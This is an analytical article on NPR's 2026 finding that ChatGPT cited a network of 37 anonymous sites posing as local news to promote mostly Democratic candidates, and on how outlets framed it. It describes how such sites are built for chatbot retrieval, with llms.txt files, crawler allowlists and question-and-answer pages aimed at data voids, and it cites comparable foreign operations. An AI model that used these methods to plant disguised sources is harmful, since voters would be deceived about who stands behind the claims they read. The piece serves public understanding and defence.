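# Reactions to the websites posing as local news that ChatGPT cited before the 2026 US midterms, and the law on political advertising disclosure

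## What did NPR find about ChatGPT and the 37 websites?

On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, the public radio broadcaster NPR reported that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT kept citing political websites with the names and look of local news outlets. The sites mostly promoted Democrats, and ChatGPT cited them when NPR asked about competitive races for the House of Representatives. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified 37 such sites as one network. NPR could not find out who ran them, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a summary published the next day. The one candidate and the one party committee that replied to NPR's questions denied any involvement.

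Researchers often call political sites posing as local news "pink slime", after a cheap filler for ground beef. The conservative site Hot Air called this network a "Democrat scheme", although NPR had not named an operator. US election law requires many political advertisers to say who paid for a message, but it is far from clear that the law covers a website that a chatbot quotes. Both the accusation and the legal question depend on what the sites contained and what NPR counted.

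### How a chatbot comes to cite a website

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. The training stops at some date, so it is of little use for a question about a House race that took shape in the autumn. For a question like that, the chatbot searches the web. Roughly, the system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches the text of some of the results, and gives that text to the model along with the question. The model uses the text to write an answer, with links, or chatbot citations, to the pages behind particular statements. A citation shows roughly where a statement came from, but it is not evidence that anybody at OpenAI has looked at the page or knows who published it.

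So the answer depends heavily on which pages the search finds, and some topics have few good ones. Researchers call such a topic a data void. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, refers to the institute's earlier work on how hostile actors can influence chatbots by publishing on subjects where authoritative information is sparse. A single congressional district is plausibly such a subject, because local newspapers, if they still exist, cover it thinly, and few pages compare the candidates issue by issue.

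A chatbot may fail to cite good local sources even where they exist. When web search was a new feature of ChatGPT, a writer for the journalism institute Poynter (2024) asked it for the news in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. It linked to the New York Post, The Sun, People magazine and a couple of property blogs, but to none of Florida's largest newspapers. ChatGPT has changed a lot since then, but *AI and Elections*, a States United Democracy Center study from before the 2026 midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, even though accuracy had improved. It also found that the two systems directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Every state has such a site, so a lack of good pages cannot fully explain the problem.

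### The Kalamazoo Beacon and the rest of the network

NPR's best-known example comes from Michigan's 4th Congressional District, in the southwest of the state, where Democratic state senator Sean McCann was challenging the Republican incumbent, Bill Huizenga. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in the district care about affordability. It put McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", linking to a site named the Kalamazoo Beacon.

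The Beacon describes itself as covering Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan and "the issues shaping lakeshore communities". The code behind its pages labels the articles as news articles, which software can read but visitors don't see. NPR counted 16 stories on the site, all about McCann, his positions or his record as a state legislator. Smith (2026), in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, gives the same count and says that ChatGPT's sources for the answer included the Beacon, so it was apparently not the only source.

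Real reporting on McCann did exist. The local station WMUK's *Sean McCann says he'll fight for affordability and against corruption* (2026) covered a press conference that McCann gave at a union office in Kalamazoo on 28 August, more than two weeks before the Beacon went online. It included McCann's accusation that Huizenga had voted for policies that might benefit him financially. It also included a detail that a campaign would rather leave out, which was that McCann had not yet decided where he stood on continuing military aid to Israel. The Beacon therefore filled only a narrow gap, by publishing many pages that set out one candidate's positions at length. A chatbot looking for the "most detailed published" plan will tend to favour whoever has published the most detail, but a more detailed plan is not necessarily a good one, nor does it show that the opponent cares less about prices.

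The Beacon was one of ten "local news" sites in the network that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. Each candidate was also the only subject of a second site, which ran opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The pairing copies a real newspaper's division between news and opinion pages, except that both sites back the same person. The ten opinion sites are probably among the 37, which would leave 17 others. Some of those operated at state level, such as the Wolverine State Report, which covered city council candidates in Michigan. The network promoted candidates for federal, state and local office. Most were Democrats, and some were seeking nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

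VisionHeight is a commercial firm whose website uses the name Vision Security. Vision Security's *About Us* says that attackers set up their infrastructure weeks before they use it, so a defender who watches that preparation gains time. Looking at how and when websites appear is also useful in a case like this one. All 37 sites went up on 15 September 2026, which, along with other technical traces, points to a single operator. VisionHeight also noted that articles appeared in large batches in September and October, and it took the volume as a sign that the operator may have used AI to write them. That is a reasonable guess, though people working with templates and a deadline can also publish in batches.

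Most of the sites were openly partisan once a reader got to them, as NPR acknowledged, and they linked to outside material such as congressional voting records. Bot Mutiny's account mentions no false statement on any of them. The sites' names and format were deceptive, and a chatbot citation makes that worse. Someone who stays in ChatGPT sees a claim about McCann next to what looks like the name of a newspaper, and misses the clue they would get from clicking through to the Beacon and finding 16 stories about one man.

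### Pages for machines

Several features of the sites make more sense if they were meant to be read by software. NPR found that the sites explicitly admit a long list of AI crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. A site owner normally gives such permissions in a file named robots.txt. Crawlers collect pages unless that file blocks them, so the operator had no technical need to list them by name. Many of the articles are also written as questions and answers. A search system can easily find a heading that closely matches a voter's question, and a chatbot can easily copy the paragraph under it into a reply.

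Every site in the network also had an llms.txt file listing its articles. Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites don't have one. An llms.txt file is a plain-text list of a website's contents for AI systems, so that they don't have to search through menus and page layouts. The company Answer.AI published the specification in September 2024.

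*The file nobody watches* (2026), by the trade site webhosting.today, reports that in June 2026 110 of 589 domains in the hosting industry, a technically minded part of the web, had an llms.txt file, or about 19%. In 28 of those 110 cases a search-optimisation plug-in had generated the file automatically, so a site owner can have one without having thought about chatbots. One such file would therefore mean little, but finding one on all 37 sites suggests a common template. Together with the crawler list, it also suggests that the template's maker wanted AI systems to read the pages. The file does not identify that person. webhosting.today points out that the specification has no provision for signing or authentication, and none of the 110 files carried a signature.

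NPR's test recorded which sites ChatGPT cited but could not show why, so it is unclear whether any of these features worked. The llms.txt files may have helped. Or ChatGPT may never have consulted them, and the sites may have done well because they had pages that matched the questions and few other sites did. Testing these explanations would require an experiment comparing matched sites with and without the features.

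Answer-engine optimisation means writing and formatting web pages so that chatbots find and repeat them, and ordinary campaigns do it openly. *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, an article in Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political professionals, says that influence over AI summaries is quickly becoming as important to a campaign as press coverage and social media. The magazine rated campaign websites on six criteria, including how easy they were to discover and how clearly they were written, and then looked at the AI summaries that common voter questions produced in 2025 races. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns and their allies to tune their message for chatbots, but that pretending to be a news outlet is deception.

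Others have also used disguised websites to try to influence chatbots. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 articles in under a month, apparently to shift chatbot answers in Israel's favour. In that case, reporters could name both the American advertising firm that ran the institute and the government that paid for it. Lawfare describes a far larger operation, the Pravda network, whose roughly 150 Moscow-based sites publish tens of thousands of articles a week. When the ratings company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from that network, they repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. That rate can't be compared with NPR's, because NewsGuard counted falsehoods and NPR counted links.

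### The test of 22 and 23 October

NPR wrote 37 questions (a separate count from the 37 websites) and put each one once to ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 of its answers. Seventeen of those answers linked to one of the sites posing as local news outlets, and two linked to one of the network's state-level sites.

For five Michigan city council candidates whom the Wolverine State Report covered, ChatGPT cited that site every time. This seems inconsistent with the numbers above, since five answers citing a state-level site would already be more than two. NPR may have asked about several candidates in one question, counted the Wolverine State Report among the local outlets, or kept these queries apart from the 37. Bot Mutiny gives both figures without reconciling them, so the total of 19 is safer to rely on.

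Gemini declined to answer seven questions and answered the other 30 without citing the network. The sites did not appear on the first page of Google's search results or in AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above the results.

Google's clean results may mean that its systems were better at recognizing sites posing as local news, but they may also reflect earlier enforcement. In early October, VisionHeight had found at least one of the sites on Google's first page, ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation there and acted on it. If it acted before 22 October, NPR tested Google after a clean-up and ChatGPT without one. The clean results may also not be independent of each other. Google says its generative AI features rely on its search rankings, so a site that drops out of the rankings could disappear from the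 AI products at the same time.

After OpenAI replied to NPR's questions with a general statement about its range of sources, NPR ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon in all five answers, but only some of them still said McCann had the most detailed affordability plan. This variation is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the wording of any single answer.

Five citations in five tries also don't establish that ChatGPT always cites the Beacon, since a chatbot that cited it only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of citing it all five times. The result does make it unlikely that the original citation was a fluke, and it shows that ChatGPT was still using the site after NPR had raised the matter with OpenAI.

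NPR's headline figure of "about half" is 19 out of 37, or 51%. NPR cautioned that it had submitted each query only once and that a chatbot can answer the same question quite differently the next time. This matters most for the results on individual questions. The total is more reliable because chance differences between answers partly cancel out. Even so, if the 37 questions were a random sample of a larger set, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 67%.

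NPR chose the questions rather than sampling them at random, and at least some concerned candidates whom the Beacon's network covered. The network's ten House "news" sites dealt with only ten of the 435 House seats, so for most districts it had nothing for ChatGPT to cite. "About half" is therefore the rate for NPR's questions on two days in October, not the share of all election questions, or even of all House questions, that led ChatGPT to the network. The rate also counts answers rather than links, so an answer with one Beacon link among several solid sources counts the same as one that relies on the Beacon alone.

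NPR did not measure how many voters saw these citations or try to estimate their effect on votes. Reporters wrote the test questions themselves, so the results do not show how often real users in Kalamazoo asked ChatGPT about affordability or how many clicked on the link. Those figures would have to come from OpenAI's logs and from the traffic records of the websites' operator, whom NPR could not identify.

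## How did Hot Air, Legal Insurrection and other outlets present the findings?

NPR could not find out who ran the 37 websites, but by the next afternoon Hot Air was blaming the Democrats. In *NPR Reveals Democrat Scheme to Rig AIs Into Deceiving Voters*, Strom (2026) credited NPR with exposing a Democratic operation. The page's summary line, which search engines and social networks may display under the headline, describes the network as a "Democrat-backed AI misinformation campaign".

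Citing NPR gave the accusation extra weight. Many conservatives consider NPR liberal, so Hot Air's readers would probably trust it more than usual when its reporting embarrassed Democrats. But although NPR had reported whom the sites promoted, it did not know who had paid for or approved them.

### What Hot Air added

Strom's headline and summary also go beyond the findings in using the plural "AIs", when only ChatGPT cited the network in NPR's test, and "Deceiving Voters", when NPR did not measure any effect on voters. "Misinformation" is easier to defend if it includes hiding who is behind a message. If it means false statements, Strom would need examples from the sites to support it, and Bot Mutiny's account of NPR's report contains none.

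The web address of Strom's article preserves what looks like an earlier headline, which described the scheme as one to "fool" AIs rather than "rig" them. "Fool" was the better word, because publishing pages in the hope that chatbots will pick them up is an attempt to deceive a system from outside. "Rig" suggests that somebody tampered with ChatGPT itself, which NPR did not report.

Hot Air also tagged the article "dark money", an American term for political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The term fits in that nobody outside the operation knows who paid for the sites, but this also means that outsiders cannot yet say the money was Democratic.

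In the article, Strom presents the network as part of a longer history of Democrats manipulating information. According to Strom, Democrats denounce misinformation to hide their own use of it, and they dominate the institutions that supply trusted information. Strom also says that Barack Obama's campaign manipulated Google's results and that Democrats have now learned to poison AI as well.

NPR's findings support only the claim about AI, and only in part. They show that somebody built websites that promoted mostly Democrats and were easy for chatbots to use, but not that the party built them. Records and witnesses could settle the claim about Obama's campaign. Even if it is true, it concerns a search engine and a campaign that ended in 2012, so it is very weak evidence of who set up websites in September 2026.

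The charge of hypocrisy seems circular. It treats the network as evidence that Democrats secretly practise what they denounce, but the main reason for attributing the network to them is the belief that they do this sort of thing. The claim about trusted institutions also fits the case rather badly, because a party with a firm hold on local news would have less need to invent a Kalamazoo newspaper.

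A record of similar conduct gives the suspicion a better basis. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) described a network of at least 51 locally branded sites that prominent Democratic operatives were creating. That makes it reasonable to ask whether Democratic operatives were also behind the 2026 network, but it doesn't show that they were.

ZeroHedge, a financial and political blog, republished Strom's article, so the accusation on both sites rested on the same findings. Readers who saw it on both might have thought that two outlets had reached the same conclusion separately.

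### Legal Insurrection's version

Smith, writing for the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection on 1 November, started from the same NPR report but wrote in the headline that ChatGPT had been "caught", and described Democrats there as the people the sites were boosting. Smith states in the summary line that "Who runs the network remains unknown" and repeats the point in the opening paragraph. In the headline, the summary and the opening paragraphs, Smith faults the chatbot and the sites but does not accuse the party.

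Smith's article in Legal Insurrection was hardly neutral. Smith joked that the Kalamazoo Beacon "apparently has a rather narrow definition of local news", and the outlet listed "media bias" among the article's keywords. But Smith supported the joke by directly quoting NPR's finding about the site's 16 stories.

The word "caught" is a little unfair to ChatGPT, which showed the links to anyone who asked. Both conservative articles also use the phrase "fake news sites", which can mean either sites that publish false stories or sites that falsely present themselves as news outlets. The phrase in Smith's summary, "fake local news sites", suggests the second meaning, which NPR's evidence supports much better than the first.

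Bot Mutiny followed NPR's reporting most closely. It attributed the finding to NPR in its headline and reported in its first paragraph that NPR could not find out who ran the sites. It also kept NPR's caveats, which make the story less dramatic.

### What officials and experts said

Few politicians have commented publicly on the network, and those who have are Democrats whom NPR approached. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom the sites promoted, told NPR that she was not behind them and did not know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, denied involvement by phone. Bot Mutiny also reports that McCann did not respond, nor did three Democratic super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections): American Bridge 21st Century, Tomorrow Together and House Majority PAC.

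The denials and the silence are both weak evidence about who ran the sites. Mendoza could speak only for her own campaign and from her own knowledge. An organisation that ran the sites would have a reason not to answer NPR, but an uninvolved one might also not have answered because it was busy with the last days of a campaign.

Few reactions from Republican officials have turned up. That is slightly surprising, because a story about disguised websites promoting Democrats was useful to them. Timing may partly explain this. NPR published the story on the Friday before the Tuesday election, which left Republican campaigns only three days to use it.

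Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta told NPR that disclosing the funding "would be obviously the ethical thing to do here", and that the operator should at least have indicated that the sites were connected. Patrick Warren, a professor at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, pointed out that disguised advertising has a long history. In Bot Mutiny's account, neither expert attributes the network to the party.

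OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements", and that the company acts when someone brings an issue to its attention. NPR could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had changed. Relying on users' judgement is a weak answer here because a site posing as local news is designed to make its source hard to judge.

### Other stories about chatbots and the election

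Hot Air presented the network as something Democrats had done to AI. Other coverage that autumn makes it look more like one example of a general weakness in chatbots.

NewsGuard published an audit on 25 September, more than a month before NPR's report. Two of its researchers described the results in Politico magazine, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quoted their warning that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, and that 81 of them (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

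NewsGuard sells labels that rate the reliability of news sources, so it benefits when people worry about unlabelled ones. Still, its count is fairly simple, and the rate is close to the 51% that NPR found for ChatGPT, though this may be a coincidence because the two tests used different questions. More importantly, NewsGuard published only ten days after the network went online, so those 37 sites probably contributed little or nothing to its result. Chatbots were already citing other partisan lookalikes, usually without a warning.

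Some of the coverage was about factual errors rather than planted content. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. Strom also wrote about chatbots and misinformation in the same few days, but was describing a hidden political campaign. The two problems can occur separately. A chatbot might copy accurate voting records from a site that hides its sponsor, or misstate an election rule after consulting respectable sources.

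The closest comparison to Hot Air's coverage, from the other side of the political spectrum, is *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), which the Washington Post published in the same week as NPR's report. It describes the Ballot Brief, a site that uses AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates. The site's founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, openly wanted chatbots to read it. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. According to Ezrick's own data, Microsoft's AI systems referenced the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

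The Post's headline did not mention a party, but a technologist's blog post about the article was titled *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). The blog post highlights Ezrick's last job, as chief marketing officer of the video service Rumble, which it describes as far-right. "Dominated" is a strong word for 22% of ChatGPT's answers, though it suits Copilot. It suits Anthropic's Claude less well, because Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits and began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently only in the Post's second round of tests.

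Werdmuller's text was more careful than the headline, describing a "potential rightward skew". The errors quoted from the Post don't establish a skew, because none of them obviously helps a party. The site credited Republican senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile, and gave several House members the wrong committee posts. These look like the mistakes of an automated system with too little checking.

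Strom saw content that favoured Democrats and concluded that Democrats were responsible for it. Werdmuller knew who was responsible for the Ballot Brief and suspected from that person's career that the content might favour the right. Werdmuller's suspicion is easier to test because anyone can compare the site's profiles of Republicans and Democrats, while testing Strom's claim requires information that the operator has kept hidden.

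### The older complaint of liberal bias

Many conservatives already believed that chatbots favoured liberals, which made NPR's report easy for them to accept. In June 2026 Fox News reported on complaints by the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for liberal bias. Its president, David Bozell, called chatbots "the next phase of media bias". Dan Schneider, a vice president of the group, said that chatbots relied disproportionately on left-wing media. He cited research by "international scientists" but did not name a study.

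Fox News ran its own test to illustrate the complaint. It had just reported on crude comments that Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, had posted from a Reddit account he later deleted. It asked three chatbots for the latest major developments involving Platner. Gemini listed four favourable items before mentioning scrutiny of his online past. Claude mentioned an old post in which Platner had called himself a communist, and cited Fox for his explanation that it was a joke, but left out the newer reports. ChatGPT described the Reddit posts as "back at the center of the campaign", but focused on how Republicans were using them and did not repeat the comments.

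This is weak evidence of a political preference. Fox asked one question about one candidate, and judged the answers largely by whether they repeated its own story. It didn't report asking a similar question about a Republican in similar trouble. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether the answers reflected liberal bias, slowness to pick up recent news, or reluctance to repeat sexual material. Google told Fox that it designs Gemini to give neutral answers, but that doesn't settle the question either.

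In another of the group's examples, ChatGPT insisted in January that nobody had assassinated the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, who was killed in September 2025. A fairly ordinary explanation is that the model's training stopped before that date and it did not search the web. Such a model could easily make the same mistake about a murdered liberal.

The complaint was recent when NPR published. On 3 September, the Media Research Center's site NewsBusters ran *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the answer "shouldn't happen" and that the company designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. Two weeks later, *ChatGPT Erases History, Hides Its Previous Response Comparing Trump to Hitler* (Moon, 2026) accused the chatbot of trying to hide the evidence. But if OpenAI thought the answer was a fault, we would expect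 the chatbot to stop giving it.

NPR found that ChatGPT was sending voters to pages that praised Democrats, which seems to confirm the Media Research Center's complaint that AI companies, or the models they train, favor liberal sources. But the network's operator apparently relied on ChatGPT citing a new and obscure site because its pages matched the question, rather than because of its politics. A Republican could exploit that too, and ChatGPT's frequent use of a site built by a former Rumble executive suggests that a conservative background doesn't do much to prevent citation. Gemini, which Fox had also presented as slanted, did not cite the network at all.

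NPR's test can't show whether ChatGPT is politically neutral, because all ten of the site network's House candidates were Democrats and there was no matching set of Republican sites for comparison. A fair test would count how often ChatGPT cited similar sites for each party, launched at the same time.

### Stealth advertising and a party scheme

NPR itself called the network stealthy political advertising. The term describes sites that promote candidates while hiding who is promoting them, and NPR had good evidence of both the promotion and the concealment.

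Calling the sites a "Democrat scheme" implies that Democrats were behind them. Supporting that claim would require evidence connecting the sites to particular Democrats, such as payments, account records or testimony from someone who worked on them. Flattering articles alone would not establish that connection, however many were found.

How strongly the sites' content suggests that Democrats were behind them also depends on who counts as a Democrat. The content is decent evidence if the word covers anyone who wants Democratic candidates to win, because most people who build 37 websites promoting mostly Democrats presumably want that. It is much weaker evidence that the party or its campaigns were responsible, since a donor or a consultant could have paid for the sites without asking anyone's permission. Hot Air's summary used the phrase "Democrat-backed", which is harder to read in the broad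 sense because backing normally means money or approval from somebody in particular.

A party can also run lookalike news sites without hiding its role. In 2014 the National Republican Congressional Committee, the Republican counterpart of the House Democrats' committee, launched about two dozen of them to attack Democratic candidates. A careless reader might have taken "Augusta Update" for a newspaper, but Time's *Republican Group Rolls Out Fake News Websites* noted a box at the bottom of the page stating that the committee had paid for the site. A committee spokesperson also defended the sites publicly.

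The 2026 network gave readers no such help. DiResta objects to that concealment, and her objection would apply equally to a network promoting Republicans. It also holds whoever ran the network, whereas Strom's accusation depends on the operator being a Democrat.

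## Does the evidence show that Democrats ran the network?

Strom's accusation combines three claims: that the sites favoured Democrats, that one operator built them, and that the party, a campaign or an allied group ordered the work. The evidence for the favouritism is about as good as it could be, and the evidence for a single operator is nearly as good, but neither helps much to establish who ordered the work.

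### Whom the sites favoured

The ten House "news" sites backed only Democrats, as anyone could check by reading them.

The rest of the network promoted mostly Democrats, but Bot Mutiny's account is unclear on whether the only exceptions were candidates for nonpartisan posts or whether there were also a few Republicans. This matters more for identifying the operator than for judging the slant, because a Democratic committee would be unlikely to promote a Republican, while a vendor with clients in both parties might.

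A full list of the candidates would also let researchers compare their races with those that particular organisations were trying to win. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes a quasi-local news site that promoted Democrats in districts a liberal dark-money group was targeting. Data leaked from an advertising portal suggested ties between the site and the group. A close match here would be a useful lead, though not proof.

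### Eight minutes on 15 September

People buy web addresses through companies called registrars, and a central registry records the time of each purchase. A site also needs a digital certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and the organisations that issue certificates publish them in public logs. An outsider can therefore work out when somebody bought an address, and roughly when they got the site ready, even if the owner's name is hidden.

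VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt, a co-founder of the forensics firm Erebus who had no part in VisionHeight's research, each gathered registry and certificate data on the 37 sites. Bot Mutiny, citing NPR, reports that their data show the operator set up every site on 15 September and registered 36 of them within eight minutes, an average of one every 13 seconds. That is too fast for someone filling in a separate order form for each address, but registrars let customers buy many addresses in one order, and a short program could also register them that quickly.

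It is very hard to believe that several people independently bought addresses for 36 of these sites in the same eight minutes and then built them to the same plan. All 37 sites had an llms.txt file and similar political content. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because people register something like 100,000 .com addresses on an ordinary day, so hundreds of unrelated ones appear in any eight-minute window. Citing the timing would also be circular if VisionHeight found the sites by searching for addresses registered in those minutes, though it must have found the one site outside the window some other way.

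Sjöstedt's check makes it unlikely that VisionHeight, a commercial firm with a discovery to publicise, misread or exaggerated the dates. But it isn't separate evidence, because Sjöstedt and VisionHeight looked at the same kinds of record.

Sjöstedt also co-wrote DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), which better shows how much such traces can prove. DFRLab gave most weight to shared tracking codes, author accounts and email addresses, because they reflect an operator's deliberate choices. It gave less weight to shared servers, page designs and images, and would not link sites merely because they used the same popular hosting company. In one group, six sites had moved to the same server between November 2025 and January 2026, and their certificates had been renewed within 12 days of one another. DFRLab considered this consistent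 with a single operator. Eight minutes is a much shorter interval than 12 days, but Bot Mutiny's account doesn't mention whether the 37 sites shared a server or tracking code.

The same investigation applied its method to a set of established Turkish news outlets and found no meaningful sign of common control, so the method doesn't find common control in every group of sites it is used on.

Even for the groups it connected, DFRLab cautioned that the technical evidence was not enough by itself to attribute them to a named operator. The same limit applies here. Someone buying a web address can use a privacy service that puts its own details in the public record, and a basic certificate shows only that the applicant controlled the address. Whoever built the sites may also have been a contractor, in which case their name would not identify the client.

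Other traces can reveal more about an organisation. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* concluded from hosting, certificates and registrars that one actor probably ran more than 50 fake news sites. It also found signs that staff worked in at least three time zones, and took their use of the tracking program Keitaro as a hint that they had to report results to a supervisor or client. Bot Mutiny's account of the 2026 network contains no comparable evidence.

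VisionHeight suggests that AI may have filled out the batches of articles, which matters mainly for estimating the size of the operation. If every site had as many stories as the Kalamazoo Beacon's 16, the network held about 600. A small newsroom would need weeks to write that many, but a language model could draft them in a day, so the volume is no sign of a large staff if VisionHeight is right. Otherwise, somebody probably paid several writers, which would point towards an organisation with a budget.

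### Denials and silence

The denials from the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and the Arizona candidate JoAnna Mendoza deserve some weight, because a staff member or vendor could later have exposed a lie and embarrassed them. Mendoza also said she didn't know who ran the sites, as one would expect if an outside group had built them without telling her.

The silence of McCann and the three Democratic super PACs adds little evidence, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one of the super PACs had a 10% chance of being responsible before NPR contacted it, and would ignore the inquiry 80% of the time if it was responsible and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Its silence would then raise the chance to about 13%. The increase stays small unless innocent groups nearly always answer reporters.

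The denials and non-replies also cover only those NPR thought to ask, which would leave out any operator it had never heard of.

### The case for a party operation

The "scheme" reading has real support. Democratic candidates stood to benefit, and whoever chose the ten House races picked ones that a few votes might decide, as a party strategist would. The sites appeared exactly seven weeks before election day. Their builder paired news with opinion, prepared the pages for AI crawlers and covered candidates from Congress down to city councils, which suggests a planned effort rather than a hobby.

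Democratic operatives had also used disguised local sites before. Axios reported that candidates and campaigns cited the sites in the operatives' 2022 network in their own advertising, which made partisan attacks look like news. Some Democrats also had the relevant skills. NOTUS reported that the two chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built Caucus AI, a tool that tracks what chatbots say about candidates and which sources they use. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to clarify their candidates' positions on specific issues online and to write content that "starts with a problem". The Beacon's material on McCann and affordability fits that advice closely.

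But most of this evidence would look the same if the operator were a Democrat with no connection to the party. Forecasters publish lists of competitive seats, and anyone could read the advice on chatbots. Republicans were also interested in the technique. A spokesperson for the Republican Senate campaign committee told NOTUS that any campaign entity ignoring language models was "at risk of falling behind".

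Campaigns could also follow the advice openly. Gehrke found in *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* that both Democratic campaigns had a "What Voters Need to Know" page on their own websites. A campaign would need an invented newspaper only to make the praise seem independent. That motive is plausible, but an outside supporter would have it too.

Some features fit a national party operation poorly. Ten seats is a short list for a House campaign committee, which would normally target a few dozen and has little reason to care about city council races in Michigan. Perhaps the ten were a trial. A state party, or a group that works on elections at every level, would explain the choice of candidates more easily. Campaign advertisements quoting the sites would strengthen the case that Democrats ran the network, because they would suggest that the campaigns at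 least knew about the sites, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Smith reports any.

### Who else could have built it?

The strongest rival explanation is probably that an allied group acted alone. Such a group would have the same reasons to favour Democrats in close races and could also work on state and local contests, and Mendoza's denial could be entirely true. The Star Spangled Media case shows that a site could realistically have ties to such a group. But there is no trace of a particular group, such as a shared employee, an advertising account or a match with its list of target races.

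If a political consultant or technology vendor built the sites, that would explain their uniform construction and the odd mixture of offices. The firm might have built them for several clients, in which case the candidates' spending reports might show payments to the same company. Or it might have built them first to show future clients that it could influence ChatGPT. Then there would be no such payments, and the candidates might know nothing about the sites. The firm would presumably want to reveal its success to somebody eventually, but it could do that in private.

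The idea that a lone supporter ran the network is more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. Ordinary .com addresses cost roughly $10 to $20 a year, so 37 of them would cost $370 to $740, and AI could have written most of the text. Covering that range of candidates still required some political knowledge, and publishing repeated batches of articles required persistence, but one motivated person with technical skills could have both.

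Someone might have built the network as an experiment. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes Median Strategies, a previously unknown polling firm that admitted faking surveys in two prominent races. One survey showed Francesca Hong leading Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor by 23 points. The firm then called the operation a "short-term social experiment" on misinformation. The episode shows that an obscure firm can get invented material into a campaign. But someone testing chatbots would more likely have built sites for both parties, to compare the results.

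Foreign governments have the means to run such a network. Lepird et al. (2025) found seven cases around the world of outsiders using deceptive local news sites to influence a community. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* describes a Russian operation that has set up more than 300 fake sites since early 2025, some disguised as local news outlets. The Cipher Brief recounts Bloomberg's review of 73 leaked documents from a sanctioned Moscow firm, which was planning reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence what search engines and AI systems present as true.

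The content of the 2026 network, however, suggests a domestic operator. CopyCop mainly tries to erode support for Ukraine, and it spreads fabricated stories. The 37 sites praised candidates for offices as minor as city council and often linked to genuine voting records. It's hard to see what Moscow would gain from a council seat in Michigan, unless it wanted to build up trusted sites for later use. Foreign operators also sometimes leave language errors. DFRLab found untranslated Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian articles, but Bot Mutiny mentions no such errors on the 37 sites. Erebus' *Hybrid Threat Intelligence* says that the firm concentrates on Russian and Chinese influence operations, so its co-founder was well placed to notice a foreign connection, but Bot Mutiny doesn't report that he found one.

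The remaining possibility, that somebody built the sites to embarrass Democrats, seems the least likely, along with a foreign operation. The scandal broke four days before the election and produced hostile headlines. But a saboteur would have spent more than six weeks publishing favourable material about Democrats in close races, and then depended on a security firm and a reporter to expose the sites in time. A saboteur would also probably have left a clue leading to the party, such as a staff member's name in a file. According to Bot Mutiny's account, neither VisionHeight nor NPR found anything that obvious.

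Based on the evidence public in early November, the operator was probably an American who wanted Democrats to win. An allied group or a consultant fits the known facts somewhat better than the national party does, mainly because of the local races, but not by enough to accuse anybody.

### Records that could identify the operator

The domain registrar probably has the most direct evidence of who ran the sites. It should have an account name, an email address, a payment record and perhaps the internet addresses the customer logged in from. The hosting company should have similar records, and logs of who uploaded the articles. These companies don't normally give customer records to reporters, but a court or an investigating agency could demand them. If the operator used a commercial AI service to write the articles, that service may have an account record too.

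Public records have exposed other operators of disguised news sites. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* connected at least six sites to the group One Nation through disclosures in the sites' ads on Meta's platforms. This method may not work for the 2026 network, because an operator who relies on ChatGPT to find readers does not need to buy ads and so leaves no ad disclosures.

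Company registrations can also fail to show who runs a site. Columbia Journalism Review reports that when the Main Street Sentinel appeared in 2022, its publisher listed only a registered agent service as an officer. Such a service receives legal papers for thousands of companies but doesn't run them.

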